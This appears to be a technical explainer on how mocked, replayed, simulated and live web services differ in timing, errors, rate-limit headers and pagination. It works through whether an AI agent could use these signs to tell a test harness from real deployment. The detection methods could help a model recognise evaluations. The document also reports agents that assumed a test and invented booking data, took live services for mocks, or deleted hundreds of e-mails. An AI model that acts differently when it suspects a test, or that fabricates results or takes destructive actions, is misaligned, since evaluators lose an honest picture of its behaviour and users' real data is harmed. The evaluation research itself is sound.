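# How Mocked and Live Services Differ in Timing, Throttling and Errors, and Whether AI Agents Can Tell

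## Stand-ins for live services and what an agent sees of them

An AI agent is a language model with tools, which are programs it can call to search a database, run a command or send a message. Many of these tools connect to online services that other companies run, such as Gmail or Slack. People usually test an agent before trusting it with a real mailbox, and much of that testing uses a substitute for the real service. The substitute may be a small program written for the test, a store of old responses, or a second language model that makes up responses. Evaluators can also keep the real service and put their own program between it and the agent.

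A stand-in can return the right data but still behave differently from the live service. Live services are sometimes slow, occasionally fail for no reason the caller can find, reject clients that send requests too often, attach metadata to each response, and split long lists into pages. Whether an agent can notice these differences depends on how responses reach it.

### One tool call from start to finish

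Suppose a user asks an agent to list the e-mails in an inbox. The model has no connection to the mailbox. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". It writes a structured block of text containing a tool name, such as `list_emails`, and arguments, such as the label INBOX and a maximum of 20 messages. The harness, the software that runs the agent, reads that block, executes the call and writes the result into the model's context (the text the model works from when it produces its next output).

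For Gmail, executing the call means sending a request over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages and programs use to exchange data with services. Google's reference page for this operation, *Method*, specifies a GET request, the HTTP request type for reading data, to the path `/gmail/v1/users/{userId}/messages`. Optional parameters set the number of messages, the labels and a search query.

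What comes back has a status code, some headers and a body. The HTTP standard of 2022, as RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) quotes it, defines the status code as a three-digit integer that describes the result of the request, between 100 and 599. The first digit gives the class, and IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry* lists five of them:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
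| 1xx | The server has the request and is continuing | 100 Continue |
| 2xx | Success | 200 OK |
| 3xx | The client must take further action | 302 Found |
| 4xx | The request has bad syntax or the server cannot fulfil it | 404 Not Found |
| 5xx | The server failed on an apparently valid request | 503 Service Unavailable |

For an agent, the last two classes differ roughly in whether to fix the request or retry it unchanged later. Headers are lines with a name and a value, such as `Content-Type: text/html`, which gives the format of the body, the part that holds the data.

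In Gmail's case, the body contains a list of messages, a token for fetching the next page, and an estimate of the total. Each entry in the list contains only a message ID and a thread ID, so a tool that shows the user anything readable, such as the sender or subject, has to fetch every message separately. Listing 20 emails therefore takes 21 HTTP requests. Each request has its own delay and chance of failing, but the model may receive a single result for all of them.

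The harness, or the tool code it runs, determines what goes into that result. Google's *List Gmail messages* has a sample program that prints an identifier and a short extract for each message. If a request fails, the program prints "An error occurred:" and the text of the error. On success, the output contains no status code, headers or timing information. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives a similar example with a weather tool. A successful call returns only the string "15 degrees". A failed one returns "ConnectionError: the weather service API is not available (HTTP 500)", with a flag that marks it as an error. The tool's developer chose that wording, and could have left out the status code or had the code retry without reporting it.

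Some failures never reach the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used convention for connecting agents to tools. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* separates tool errors, which the model reads, from protocol errors, which the surrounding software handles without passing them to the model. MCP advises tool authors to report anything the model can recover from as a tool error, including "a transient upstream fault", but nothing forces them to.

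Anthropic explains that Claude receives a tool's schema (its name, description and permitted arguments) and the result it returns, but never its implementation. A model that calls `list_emails` therefore cannot look inside the tool to see whether it contacts Google or reads a file on an evaluator's laptop. An agent with a command line can learn more, because it can send requests itself with a program such as `curl`, print the headers and time the response.

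### Four arrangements behind the same tool

An evaluator can replace the service that handles a tool's requests without changing the tool's name, description or output format.

A mock is a program that stands in for a service and returns answers written or computed for the test. A crude mock of Gmail would return the same three messages to every request. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built a far more elaborate one for *ClawsBench*, a benchmark of office tasks. It covers 62 of the 67 operations in Gmail's interface and keeps the mailbox in a small database, so a message the agent deletes is missing from the next listing. To check the mock, they captured requests and responses from real accounts and compared field names, value types and the side effects of each change.

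A replay returns responses recorded earlier from the real service. Their content is genuine, but the agent may send a request that nobody recorded. For example, the recording may hold the first 100 messages of an inbox, while the agent searches for mail from one sender. *Firefly* (2026), a system for generating training data from real interfaces, first looks the call up in its store. If the call differs from a recorded one only in a minor detail, such as the file format, a language model writes a new response based on the recordings. If it differs in meaning, the agent gets an explicit error. When *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, has no recording of a call, its software retrieves the eight most similar recorded calls and a language model writes a plausible response in the same format. Gmail would have run the search, so returning an error introduces a failure that the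 live service would not have produced. Inventing a plausible response avoids the error but gives the agent data that no service returned.

In an LLM-simulated service, a language model writes each response when the request arrives. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) does this for phone apps. It prompts the model to act as "an API simulation engine" (an API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs) and supplies the documentation. The prompt also includes earlier calls and their simulated results, so that an e-mail from the first listing is still there when the agent opens it. Finally, it includes the task that the user gave the agent. Gmail's servers have no access to the task, but a simulator that does could easily shape the mailbox around it. *SynthTools* (2025) splits the simulation into two stages. The model first checks the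 call, including whether its fields are consistent with each other, and then either generates new data or works out the response from a description of the system's current state.

A live proxy forwards the agent's requests to the real service and can log, filter or alter the traffic. For the e-mail agent, a proxy might pass on requests to read messages and block requests to send or delete them. The agent then gets its list of messages from Google, with Google's delays and faults, plus the time the proxy adds.

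Programs had trouble telling who wrote a response before AI agents existed. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) discusses captive portals, the login pages that some networks serve in place of the page a visitor asked for. Programs cannot tell the portal's response from that of the server they meant to reach, so the standard introduced status code 511, which a portal can send to identify itself. An evaluator's proxy has no reason to send that code. Encrypted connections let the client check the server's identity, but here the client is the harness, which the evaluator also controls.

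A single test can also combine mock and live services. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report a joint exercise by the AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore in which most tools were mock servers on local machines. Slack was hard to reproduce in an equivalent form, so they connected the agent to a real workspace. One of their tasks involves a code repository, a file system, a database, a blog and Slack, so whether the agent is using a live service depends on the tool.

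### Why evaluators use stand-ins

Mail keeps arriving in a live inbox, so the same request returns different lists on Monday and Tuesday, and two agents tested on different days face different tasks. *Firefly* avoids this by using recordings, whose responses do not depend on when the agent calls or on the state of live servers. A mock with its own database goes further, because the evaluator can restore its original state. Li and colleagues save the database before each task and compare it with the database afterwards, so they can score what the agent changed rather than what it claimed. They ran 7,224 trials, and restoring every label and draft in a real Google account that many times would be very laborious, even if Google permitted it.

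Live services limit how many requests a client may make in a given period, which makes large evaluations difficult. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 500 scenarios, for a total of 8,500 conversations that may each call several tools. They cite rate limits as one reason live production tools are unsuitable for evaluation on that scale. The tools also often lack an isolated test environment, and an agent might change real customers' data. They had a language model simulate the tools' responses instead.

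An agent can also do damage that nobody can undo, such as sending an e-mail to the wrong person. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent deleted hundreds of e-mails after its safety instructions had dropped out of its context. A test designed to find such behaviour will probably trigger it sometimes, so it should not run on anyone's real mail.

Stand-ins also let evaluators control the setting. Baek and colleagues adjusted timestamps to fit each scenario's story, which a live service would not have allowed. They also masked local domain names and file paths, since an address on the test machine could reveal the setup.

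### Five kinds of signature

A signature is a measurable pattern in a service's behaviour that is more likely in a live service than in a stand-in, or vice versa. Five kinds matter most.

Latency is the time between sending a request and receiving the response. For a live service, it varies with distance, load and chance, and the slowest few percent of requests, called the tail, can take many times as long as a typical one. The latency of a mock on the same machine varies little unless someone adds variation. An LLM-simulated service takes as long as the language model needs to write the response.

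Transient failures go away without any correction, so a later retry succeeds. A live mail service may return a 503 and then, a few seconds later, the list of messages. A mock fails this way only if it has a bug or someone programmed the failure.

A server throttles a client that exceeds its rate limit, usually by returning status 429, "Too Many Requests". Nottingham and Fielding allow the server to add a `Retry-After` header that gives the waiting time in seconds. Their example has a limit of 50 requests an hour and a wait of 3,600 seconds. Servers may also drop connections instead of returning a 429.

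Every HTTP response has headers, which live services often use for request identifiers, remaining usage allowances and caching instructions. Tests don't need much of this information, and someone building a mock can leave these headers out and still return a correct response body.

Pagination delivers a long result list in parts. Gmail returns 100 messages by default and 500 at most, with a `nextPageToken` that the client uses to request the next part. A mock mailbox with 30 messages never needs a second page at the default setting.

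None of these is proof, and some are weak evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a mock after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by P(observation | mock) / P(observation | live). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a live service fails on one request in 200, independently each time, and a mock never fails. Fifty clean responses in a row then have probability 1 with the mock and 0.995⁵⁰, about 0.78, with the live service. The ratio is about 1.3, so somebody who began at even odds should now think a mock about 56% likely. A single 503 would rule out a mock, but only if mocks never failed. Laskar and colleagues built configurable failures into their simulated tools, and a 503 might be very weak evidence against a mock like theirs. The text that an agent reads may also not show all five.

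### Why the difference matters

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Recognizing a mock is slightly different, because programmers run software against mocks every day without evaluating a model, and a test can use a real service, as the Korean and Singaporean exercise did with its Slack workspace. Still, a fake mailbox is reasonable evidence of a test. An agent that infers it is being tested may act more carefully because it expects to be graded, or less carefully because it can't damage anything real. Either way, the evaluator wanted to know how the agent would treat a real person's mail but learns only how it treats a test mailbox.

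Evaluators hope an agent will mistake a mock for the live service. The dangerous mistake is to take a live service for a mock, as Claude models did in 2026. An agent convinced that a real mailbox is fake has little reason to hesitate before forwarding a confidential message or emptying a folder.

Baek and colleagues describe a smaller case, a flight-booking task in which the booking site did not open. The agent's reasoning first attributed this to the way flight aggregators work, then continued, "Since this is a demo/test environment, let me simulate the booking process." It then began inventing reservation details to put in the user's calendar. A site's failure to open is poor evidence of a simulation, because live sites fail too. Even if the agent had been right about the site, the calendar could still have been real. Baek and colleagues report that in another run of the same scenario,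 an agent's entries were real Google Calendar events.

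## Response times and failures of live web APIs, measured from outside

How much an agent should infer from a slow or failed call depends on how slow live services usually are and how often they fail. Some providers publish figures, but they measure on their own side of the network, which leaves out the network between them and the agent. For *Benchmarking Web API Quality*, Bermbach and Wittern (2016) measured public web APIs from the client's side for three months, and they repeated the experiment in 2018.

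### Fifteen endpoints, seven regions

The study used 15 endpoints (an endpoint is one address combined with one type of request) from providers that included Google, Apple, Amazon, Twitter and Wikipedia. The requests were simple reads, such as fetching an encyclopedia article or looking up the weather at an address. None of the endpoints required a login, because logging in adds round trips, sometimes to a third party, that would have distorted the timings.

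Bermbach and Wittern rented a machine in each of seven Amazon cloud regions (Virginia, Oregon, Ireland, Singapore, Sydney, Tokyo and São Paulo). Each machine contacted every endpoint every five minutes from 20 August to 20 November 2015, over both HTTP and HTTPS where the endpoint offered both. That makes about 26,500 requests per machine, endpoint and protocol. The published results refer to the APIs by code names, API-1 to API-15, to avoid discrediting particular providers.

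Latency varied widely with the caller's location. For an average endpoint, the mean latency from the slowest region was about nine times the mean from the fastest. This factor was smallest for API-7, at 1.64, and was over 27 for API-5. Bermbach and Wittern's *Benchmarking Web API Quality – Revisited* (2020) reports an average factor of 10.9 for the 2018 run. A mock that uses delays measured from Virginia will probably not match the latency an agent in Sydney would get from the live service.

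Latency also varied a lot among requests from the same region. Requests from Sydney to API-1 averaged 1.4 seconds with a standard deviation of 6.9 seconds, and the slowest took 498 seconds. In 2018, many of API-8's responses took 30 to 150 milliseconds (ms) to reach the machine in Ireland, but another large group took 400 to 1,500 ms. Across seven of the APIs, 69 requests took over a minute that year.

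These figures also go out of date. Between 2015 and 2018, the 90th-percentile latency, averaged over regions, rose for eight APIs and fell for three.

### How often the calls failed

The availability figures in the 2016 paper were wrong. Bermbach and Wittern's program ran a separate thread for each combination of endpoint, protocol and region, and 26 of the 259 threads stopped during the 2015 run without leaving an error message. They counted the missing data as outages. They had written in the 2016 paper that they could rule out crashes in their own software, and they noticed the mistake only in 2019.

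The corrected success rates for 2015 leave out two endpoints that closed for good during the run:

| Run | Protocol | Worst endpoint | Best endpoint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | HTTP | 94.84% | 99.992% | 99.40% |
| 2015 | HTTPS | 94.79% | 99.990% | 99.38% |
| 2018 | HTTP | 99.69% | 99.998% | 99.94% |
| 2018 | HTTPS | 99.71% | 99.993% | 99.93% |

These figures seem to count error responses as failures, although Bermbach and Wittern label them "accessibility", which by their own definition would count even an error message from the server as a response. Including the two closed endpoints lowers the 2015 HTTP average to 91.43%. One of them scored 32.99%, the new minimum, so the other must have scored about 54%, even though it had kept responding with 401 errors (a demand for authentication). On that reading, roughly one request in 1,500 failed in 2018.

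In 2018, between 80% and 87% of failed requests returned a 5xx status code, depending on the protocol. The rest got no response because they timed out or the connection broke. A mock that imitates failure only by returning a 503 leaves out these timeouts and broken connections.

Many failures seem to have been local. When a request failed from one region in 2018, a request from at least one other region succeeded 99% of the time on average. Bermbach and Wittern warn that this figure is probably too high, because the two requests could be up to five minutes apart and a short worldwide outage might have ended in between. But they also saw longer outages that affected only one region.

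The fifteen endpoints are a small sample and cover only reads that need no login. Bermbach and Wittern caution against generalizing their findings to endpoints with authentication, which would include a private mailbox. They also think availability may be worse than they measured, since a cache can answer a simple read even when the system behind it is failing.

### Agents' tools in 2025 and 2026

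Agents now reach many services through MCP servers, programs that offer tools in the MCP format. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tested 179 server addresses from two public registries, and only 76 (42.5%) accepted a connection within five seconds. Many of the others were probably abandoned entries rather than working services that were temporarily failing.

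In *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security survey of MCP servers on the open internet, one scan confirmed 464 servers, of which 193 were unreachable about three days later. The survey attributes this to short-lived deployments on shared hosting platforms. By comparison, 4 of Bermbach and Wittern's 14 HTTP endpoints had disappeared by the start of their second run, more than two years after the first began. Since real services also disappear, an agent that finds a tool dead can infer very little about whether it was ever real.

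*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 432,510 tool calls from 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The median call took 0.3 seconds, the 90th percentile was 13.6 seconds and the 99th was 3.6 minutes. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of the total but 85% of the time agents spent on tools. Most of these calls run commands or edit files on a developer's machine, so a slow one may well be a long test run rather than a slow web service. The figures are therefore better evidence of the delays agents are used to than of any one API's response times.

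Response times can be very consistent when calls never leave the machine. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) reports a median of 0.39 ms and a 99th percentile of 0.48 ms for 100 HTTP calls to an MCP server on the same computer. The 99th percentile is about a quarter above the median there, compared with 720 times the median in the coding agents' traces.

### Where slow requests come from

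Signal travel time and server processing set a minimum response time for a live API, but there is hardly any maximum. As a result, most responses arrive near the minimum, with a long tail of slow ones. Dean and Barroso (2013) explain this tail in *The Tail at Scale*, drawing on experience with Google's systems.

Queues are one common cause of variation in response times. A request may wait behind others at several servers and network switches, and for many services the time varies much less once a server has started processing it. Servers also run background tasks, such as compacting logs or rebuilding lost data, which compete with incoming requests for resources. Solid-state drives periodically reclaim space, which can make a read 100 times slower.

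Caches make response times more uneven. They store recent answers for quick access, so repeated requests are faster than new ones. Caching might explain API-8's two groups of response times in Ireland, although Bermbach and Wittern don't give a cause. Dean and Barroso point out that caching does not directly address the slowest responses unless all the data in use fits in the cache.

Cold starts also cause delays. A hosting platform may shut down a program that nobody is using, and the next request has to wait while it starts again. Hardware in a power-saving mode causes a similar but shorter delay. Rajib, Zheng and Lou (2026) found in *AgentServeSim* that the first call to a language-model server after it had been idle was delayed by roughly 60 ms.

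Large services also split one request among many servers, which Dean and Barroso call fan-out, and must wait for the slowest one. If each server usually answers in 10 ms but takes over a second once in 100 requests, a request that needs answers from 100 such servers has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of taking over a second. In a real Google service, the 99th-percentile latency was 10 ms for a single server's response but 140 ms for all the responses to arrive.

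The same arithmetic applies to an agent's tools. Listing 20 e-mails from Gmail takes 21 requests, as described earlier. If each request has a 1% chance of being slow, about 19% of listings will include at least one slow request.

Latency also changes with load, which varies over the day and makes queues longer or shorter. Larger responses take longer to send, all else being equal. When Bermbach and Wittern had to replace API-4's very large resource with one less than a thousandth of its size, latency dropped drastically. But API-7 got much faster between the two runs even though its response had grown by a quarter, perhaps because of better caching, bigger servers or a faster network.

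Response time also depends on whether a request reuses an open connection. The first HTTPS request to a service may have to look up the server's address, open a connection and negotiate encryption. Later requests over the same connection skip all three steps.

Providers can shorten the tail with hedged requests, one of the methods Dean and Barroso describe. If one server has not answered after a short delay, the system sends the same request to another server that holds a copy of the data. In a Google test that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, hedging after 10 ms cut the 99.9th-percentile latency from 1,800 ms to 74 ms and increased the number of requests by 2%. A live service can therefore have a fairly short tail, so the absence of very slow calls is only weak evidence that an agent is using a mock.

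### Reading a median and a 99th percentile off a curve

The lognormal distribution is a common approximation for latency. It assumes that the logarithm of the latency, rather than the latency itself, follows a bell curve. For a latency t greater than zero, its density is

f(t) = 1 / (tσ√(2π)) × exp(−(ln t − μ)² / (2σ²)),

where μ is the mean of ln t and σ is its standard deviation. The median is e^μ. In a bell curve, 99% of the values lie below the point 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so the 99th percentile is e^(μ + 2.326σ).

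Rajib and colleagues recorded tool calls in 100 runs of a function-calling benchmark, with a median duration of 1.06 seconds and a 99th percentile of 5.7 seconds. A lognormal distribution matched to those two values has μ = ln 1.06 ≈ 0.058 and σ = (ln 5.7 − ln 1.06) / 2.326 ≈ 0.72. Its mean, e^(μ + σ²/2), is 1.38 seconds, close to the measured mean of 1.39.

The fit is sometimes worse. One set of coding tasks in the same paper had a median of 0.20 seconds and a 99th percentile of 18.6 seconds. The formula gives a mean of 1.33 seconds for these tasks, but the measured mean was 1.09. A single lognormal curve also has only one peak, so it cannot reproduce the two in API-8's distribution.

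### How much one timed call tells

An imaginary live service with a median response time of 200 ms and the same σ of 0.72 has a 99th percentile of about 1.1 seconds. Suppose a client times a single call and gets the answer in 1 ms.

Under the lognormal curve, this live service would answer within 2 ms about once in 10 billion calls, while a mock on the same machine would nearly always do so, a likelihood ratio of about 10 billion to 1 in favour of the mock. This ratio is unreliable because the curve leaves out ordinary reasons why a live call might be so fast. For example, the harness may have cached an earlier response, or the service may run in the same data centre. If one live setup in 100 is like that, the ratio falls to about 100 to 1. A mock is still 99% likely if mock and live were equally likely to begin with.

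The speed of light supports the same conclusion. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so whatever answered in 1 ms was at most 100 kilometres away.

The measured response time also depends on where it is measured. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues compared how long a tool ran with the total time between the agent's call and its result. The difference had a median of 0.13 seconds and a 99th percentile of 10 seconds, and may include waiting for permission and starting a shell. Timing the whole exchange could therefore give well over 100 ms for a mock that responded in 1 ms. A program that times only the request avoids most of this overhead, but the model may not see any timing at all.

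Mocking tools have delay settings, so an evaluator can also slow the mock down. If the mock always waits exactly 200 ms, one call looks ordinary, but two calls may not. Two independent draws from the lognormal curve above fall within 1 ms of each other about 0.4% of the time, while the fixed delay would produce such a match almost every time, making a match over 200 times as likely with the mock. Some live services have steadier response times, particularly over a connection that is already open, and for them the ratio would be lower.

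### How little clean calls tell

Errors are much less informative, as the earlier example of fifty clean responses showed. If each call to a live service fails independently with probability p, and the mock never fails, then n clean calls in a row are (1 − p)⁻ⁿ times as likely from the mock as from the live service.

The table shows this factor after 50 clean calls and how many clean calls it takes to reach 20 to 1. At that ratio, someone who started at even odds should think a mock is about 95% likely.

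| Failure rate p | Ratio after 50 clean calls | Clean calls for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.65 | 299 |
| 0.31% (worst HTTP endpoint in 2018) | 1.17 | 965 |
| 0.1% | 1.05 | 2,995 |
| 0.06% (average HTTP endpoint in 2018) | 1.03 | 4,992 |

For small p, the last column is close to 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Few agents call one service 5,000 times in a session. For Bermbach and Wittern's best endpoint of 2018, which failed on 0.002% of HTTP requests, the figure would be about 150,000 calls.

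The calculation also assumes that the client knows p, and an average over many services can be misleading. About 94% of failed requests in 2015 came from the two endpoints that closed. If those endpoints are included, the average HTTP failure rate for the year is 8.57%, and the formula reaches 20 to 1 after 34 clean calls. The other twelve HTTP endpoints failed on 0.6% of requests on average, and at that rate it takes 498 clean calls to reach 20 to 1.

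The assumption that failures are independent is even more doubtful. A crashed server or a broken network link tends to fail one request after another until somebody repairs it, so failures come in bursts. For the same overall failure rate, bursts leave longer stretches without failures, so such a stretch is weaker evidence of a mock.

A simple model shows how much weaker the evidence from a run of clean calls is when failures come in bursts. Let m be the average number of failed calls in a burst, and let a be the probability that a call fails right after a successful one. For an overall failure rate of p, a must equal p / (m(1 − p)). The probability of n clean calls is then (1 − p)(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹, since the service must be working at the first call and stay working for the next n − 1.

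If p is 1% and bursts average ten failures, a is about 0.1%. Fifty clean calls then favour the mock by only 1.06 to 1, compared with 1.65 to 1 if failures were independent. Reaching 20 to 1 takes 2,956 clean calls instead of 299, so each clean call provides about a tenth as much evidence.

Real outages last for a period of time, not a set number of calls. If a service is down for a few hours at a time and an agent makes all its calls within a minute, those calls will nearly always succeed or fail together. The ratio then stays near 1 / (1 − p), or about 1.01 at a failure rate of 1%, whether the agent makes five calls or five hundred. The same calls spread over several months would be much closer to independent.

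A single network fault can also disable several of an agent's tools at once, such as its calendar, search tool and database, if they share that network. Of the 76 MCP servers that Sohail reached, 65 were on Cloudflare's network. His sample probably overstates the concentration, because most of it came from a single registry whose reachable servers all shared one hosting platform. Mocks that fail independently at random would not reproduce these simultaneous failures.

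### The right delays in the wrong order

If an evaluator measures a live service's response times and has the mock draw each delay independently from that distribution, the mock's median and 99th percentile will match the live service's over many calls. However, any pattern from one call to the next will be lost, just as it would be if a day's recorded response times were shuffled.

Slow calls to live services come in runs because the causes of delay persist. If a queue is long now, it will probably still be long a second later. For example, if a service is slow on 10% of calls, in runs of ten on average, then after one slow call the next is slow 90% of the time. In a mock that draws each delay independently, the next call would be slow only 10% of the time. The chance that any particular ten calls in a row are all slow is about 4% for the live service and one in 10 billion for the mock.

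Statisticians measure this with the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each value in a series and the next. It is near zero for independent draws and positive when slow calls tend to follow slow calls.

Response times also depend on what the client has just done. The first call is slower than the second because it has to open a connection, and a repeated request for the same record may be answered from a cache. Response times drawn independently also don't depend on the request, so searching 10,000 messages would take no longer on average than fetching one.

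Rajib and colleagues compared their simulator with a real server running the same function-calling jobs. The simulator does not model the 60 ms the server takes to wake up after an idle gap. When jobs arrived slowly, the simulated jobs finished 5.5% too soon on average. At the highest arrival rate, the real server never became idle, and the error shrank to 2.5%.

However, this kind of correlation doesn't always appear. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) reports a lag-1 autocorrelation of only 0.033 for the time between successive actions in an instrumented coding agent. Each interval included the model's writing time and the time taken by whichever tool it used, so the mixture could easily have hidden a pattern in any one tool. Live services may also have less correlation than the queue example suggests. Dean and Barroso expect many slowdowns to affect only one copy of a server at a time,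 in which case the next request may go to a healthy copy and come back quickly.

Network security has an older version of this problem in honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract attackers and record what they do. Some honeypot software emulates many hosts, and the network links between them, on a single machine. In the 2000s, security researchers recognised these emulated hosts by their timing, because the delays followed a different pattern from those of real machines and links. They also proposed countermeasures to make the emulated delays more realistic.

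## Throttling, headers and pagination in GitHub's REST API

Rate limits and pagination also link one response to the next. A service that limits requests often reports a running count in its headers, and one that splits a list into pages must track where each page begins. GitHub, which hosts software projects and the discussions around them, documents both for its REST API. In a REST API, each address stands for one thing, such as a project or a bug report.

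### Limits and refusals

According to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, a client that does not log in can make 60 requests an hour per network address. A client with a user's access token, a string that works like a password, can make 5,000. Some apps owned by corporate customers can make 15,000. These are the primary limits, and all requests made for one user add to the same count. If an app with the 15,000 limit makes 10,000 requests for a user, that user's own scripts, which are limited to 5,000, have none left for that hour.

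Secondary limits restrict bursts. A client may have at most 100 requests running at once and use at most 900 points a minute on one endpoint. Most reads count as one point and most writes as five, so 180 writes would use up the allowance. GitHub can change these limits without notice, applies some for reasons it does not disclose, and gives clients no way to check how close they are.

Five headers report the state of the primary limit:

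| Header | Content |
|---|---|
| `x-ratelimit-limit` | Requests allowed per hour |
| `x-ratelimit-remaining` | Requests left in the current window |
| `x-ratelimit-used` | Requests made in the current window |
| `x-ratelimit-reset` | When the window ends, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `x-ratelimit-resource` | Which limit the request counted against, since searches, for example, have their own |

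GitHub's responses also have an `x-github-request-id` header, with a new identifier for each request that helps support staff trace it.

A client that exceeds a primary or secondary rate limit gets a 403 or a 429, and GitHub doesn't document when it returns each. Since 403 usually means that the client lacks permission, an agent that reads only the status code may look for a permission problem that doesn't exist. The rest of the response shows which limit the client exceeded. If it was the primary limit, `x-ratelimit-remaining` is 0. That value may still be in the thousands after the client exceeds a secondary limit, but the error message mentions the secondary limit.

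When GitHub refuses a request because of a rate limit, the client should wait as long as the `retry-after` header specifies. If the response has no such header and no requests remain, the client should wait until the reset time. If some requests do remain, it should wait at least a minute, and longer after each further refusal. GitHub may ban an integration that keeps sending requests while it is being throttled.

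### Fixed windows and token buckets

GitHub doesn't name the algorithm behind its primary limit, but a count that resets at a stated time fits a fixed window. A server can run one like this:

1. At the client's first request, set the count to zero and the reset time to an hour from now.
2. At every later request, check whether the reset time has passed. If it has, set the count back to zero and choose a new reset time.
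3. If the count is below the limit, add one and serve the request. Otherwise refuse it.

A token bucket has no window. The tokens here are units of permission and have nothing to do with access tokens. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens per second:

1. Start with b tokens.
2. At each request, work out the time Δt since the previous one and set the number of tokens to min(b, tokens + rΔt).
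3. If there is at least one token, remove it and serve the request. Otherwise refuse it.

The two algorithms refuse requests in different patterns. If the limit is 60 requests an hour and a client sends one every ten seconds, the fixed window serves the first 60 in just under ten minutes and refuses the next 300. The full allowance of 60 requests then returns at once. A bucket that holds 60 tokens and gains one a minute serves the first 71 requests, because it refills a little while the client is emptying it. After that it serves one request in six. Over the first hour the bucket serves 119 requests, compared with 60 for the window.

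The client under the fixed window has 50 minutes to wait when it is first refused, and less at each later attempt, while the client under the token bucket never waits more than a minute for the next token. Fixed windows also let a client send 60 requests just before the reset and another 60 just after.

With either algorithm, a client that waits long enough gets through. An easy way to inject 429 errors is to have a mock refuse one request in ten at random, but this matches neither algorithm, because waiting doesn't change the next request's chance of being refused. A client can notice this after a few refusals if it retries immediately and succeeds when the stated wait has 50 minutes left.

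### What the HTTP standards require

RFC 6585, a standard by Nottingham and Fielding, defines status 429. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, publishes Internet standards.) A 429 response should explain why the server refused the request. As quoted in devtool.tech's *429 Too Many Requests*, the standard does not specify how a server identifies users or counts their requests, but it forbids caches from storing a 429 response.

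RFC 9110, the 2022 HTTP standard, requires a server with a clock to send a `Date` header with every 2xx, 3xx and 4xx response, as quoted in *DATE-HEADER*, a page from a suite of compliance tests. The header is optional for 1xx and 5xx responses. Many web frameworks add the current date automatically, so even a crude mock often gets this header right, but a replay that returns the recorded headers sends an old date.

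Neither standard defines headers for the remaining quota, so GitHub's `x-ratelimit` fields are its own version of a common convention. Other services use similar names with different meanings. For example, a reset field may hold seconds, milliseconds or a date. GitHub's holds a Unix timestamp in seconds, so a developer used to another service who writes 60 in a GitHub mock to mean "in one minute" sets the reset time to 00:01 UTC on 1 January 1970.

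*RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller, 2026) proposes a standard format. One header describes the policy, so `RateLimit-Policy: "hour";q=1000;w=3600` means 1,000 requests in 3,600 seconds. The other gives the current state, so `RateLimit: "hour";r=100;t=600` means that 100 requests remain for the next 600 seconds. The time is a countdown because the client's clock may differ from the server's. A replay would show the same countdown value each time.

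The proposal, *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, is still a draft. Its IETF revision history starts in December 2020 and shows that the draft has twice expired before a new version arrived. In January 2026, Pardue's *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review* found the technical design apparently sound but rated the document "Not Ready", mainly because it lacked precision. Version 11 followed on 23 May and will expire on 24 November 2026 unless another version replaces it. The parameter names are also unsettled, since the editors' working copy from April uses `a` and `w` where version 11 uses `r` and `t`.

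The draft also allows behaviour that looks inconsistent. In one of its examples, an overloaded server lowers the remaining quota from 60 to 20 after a single request. In another, a client with no quota left sends a request and gets a normal response. A live service that follows the draft could therefore report strange quotas. GitHub's documentation describes a plain count, so an unexplained jump in its API's quota is stronger evidence of a mock.

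### Three responses in a row

Suppose an agent with a command line is waiting for a reply on GitHub and requests the same discussion three times, 30 seconds apart. The table gives invented headers for the live service and for a replay of one response recorded in March, with reset times written as clock times and identifiers shortened.

| Header | Live service | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| `date` | 7 October, 10:00:05, 10:00:35, 10:01:05 | 10 March, 15:20:44, three times |
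| `x-ratelimit-remaining` | 4,987, 4,986, 4,985 | 4,871, three times |
| `x-ratelimit-used` | 13, 14, 15 | 129, three times |
| `x-ratelimit-reset` | 7 October, 10:41:30, three times | 10 March, 15:58:02, three times |
| `x-github-request-id` | A1F3, 7C20, E95B | 52D8, three times |

The first replayed response is internally consistent because GitHub really did send it in March. The used and remaining requests add up to 5,000, and the reset time is 37 minutes after the date. The agent can tell that the response is old only if it knows today's date. With the second response, it no longer needs the date, because the count of used requests has not gone up and the request identifier repeats an earlier one.

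A cache could produce the same result on the live service, since a stored copy keeps its original date, according to http.dev's *Date*. The copy would also have the old quota, reset time and identifier, which is why Polli and colleagues advise clients to ignore quota headers on cached responses.

A single cached copy can produce all four signs of a replay (the old date, the unchanged quota, the expired reset time and the repeated identifier), so they are not independent evidence. Suppose the replay always produces all four, while the live service produces them only when a cache answers, which happens in one series of requests out of 50. Each sign then favours the replay by 50 to 1, and so do all four together. Multiplying the four ratios would give over six million to one, but this would count the same evidence four times. The ratio is higher than 50 to 1 if the copy is seven months old,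 since a cache would normally keep a busy discussion for seconds or minutes.

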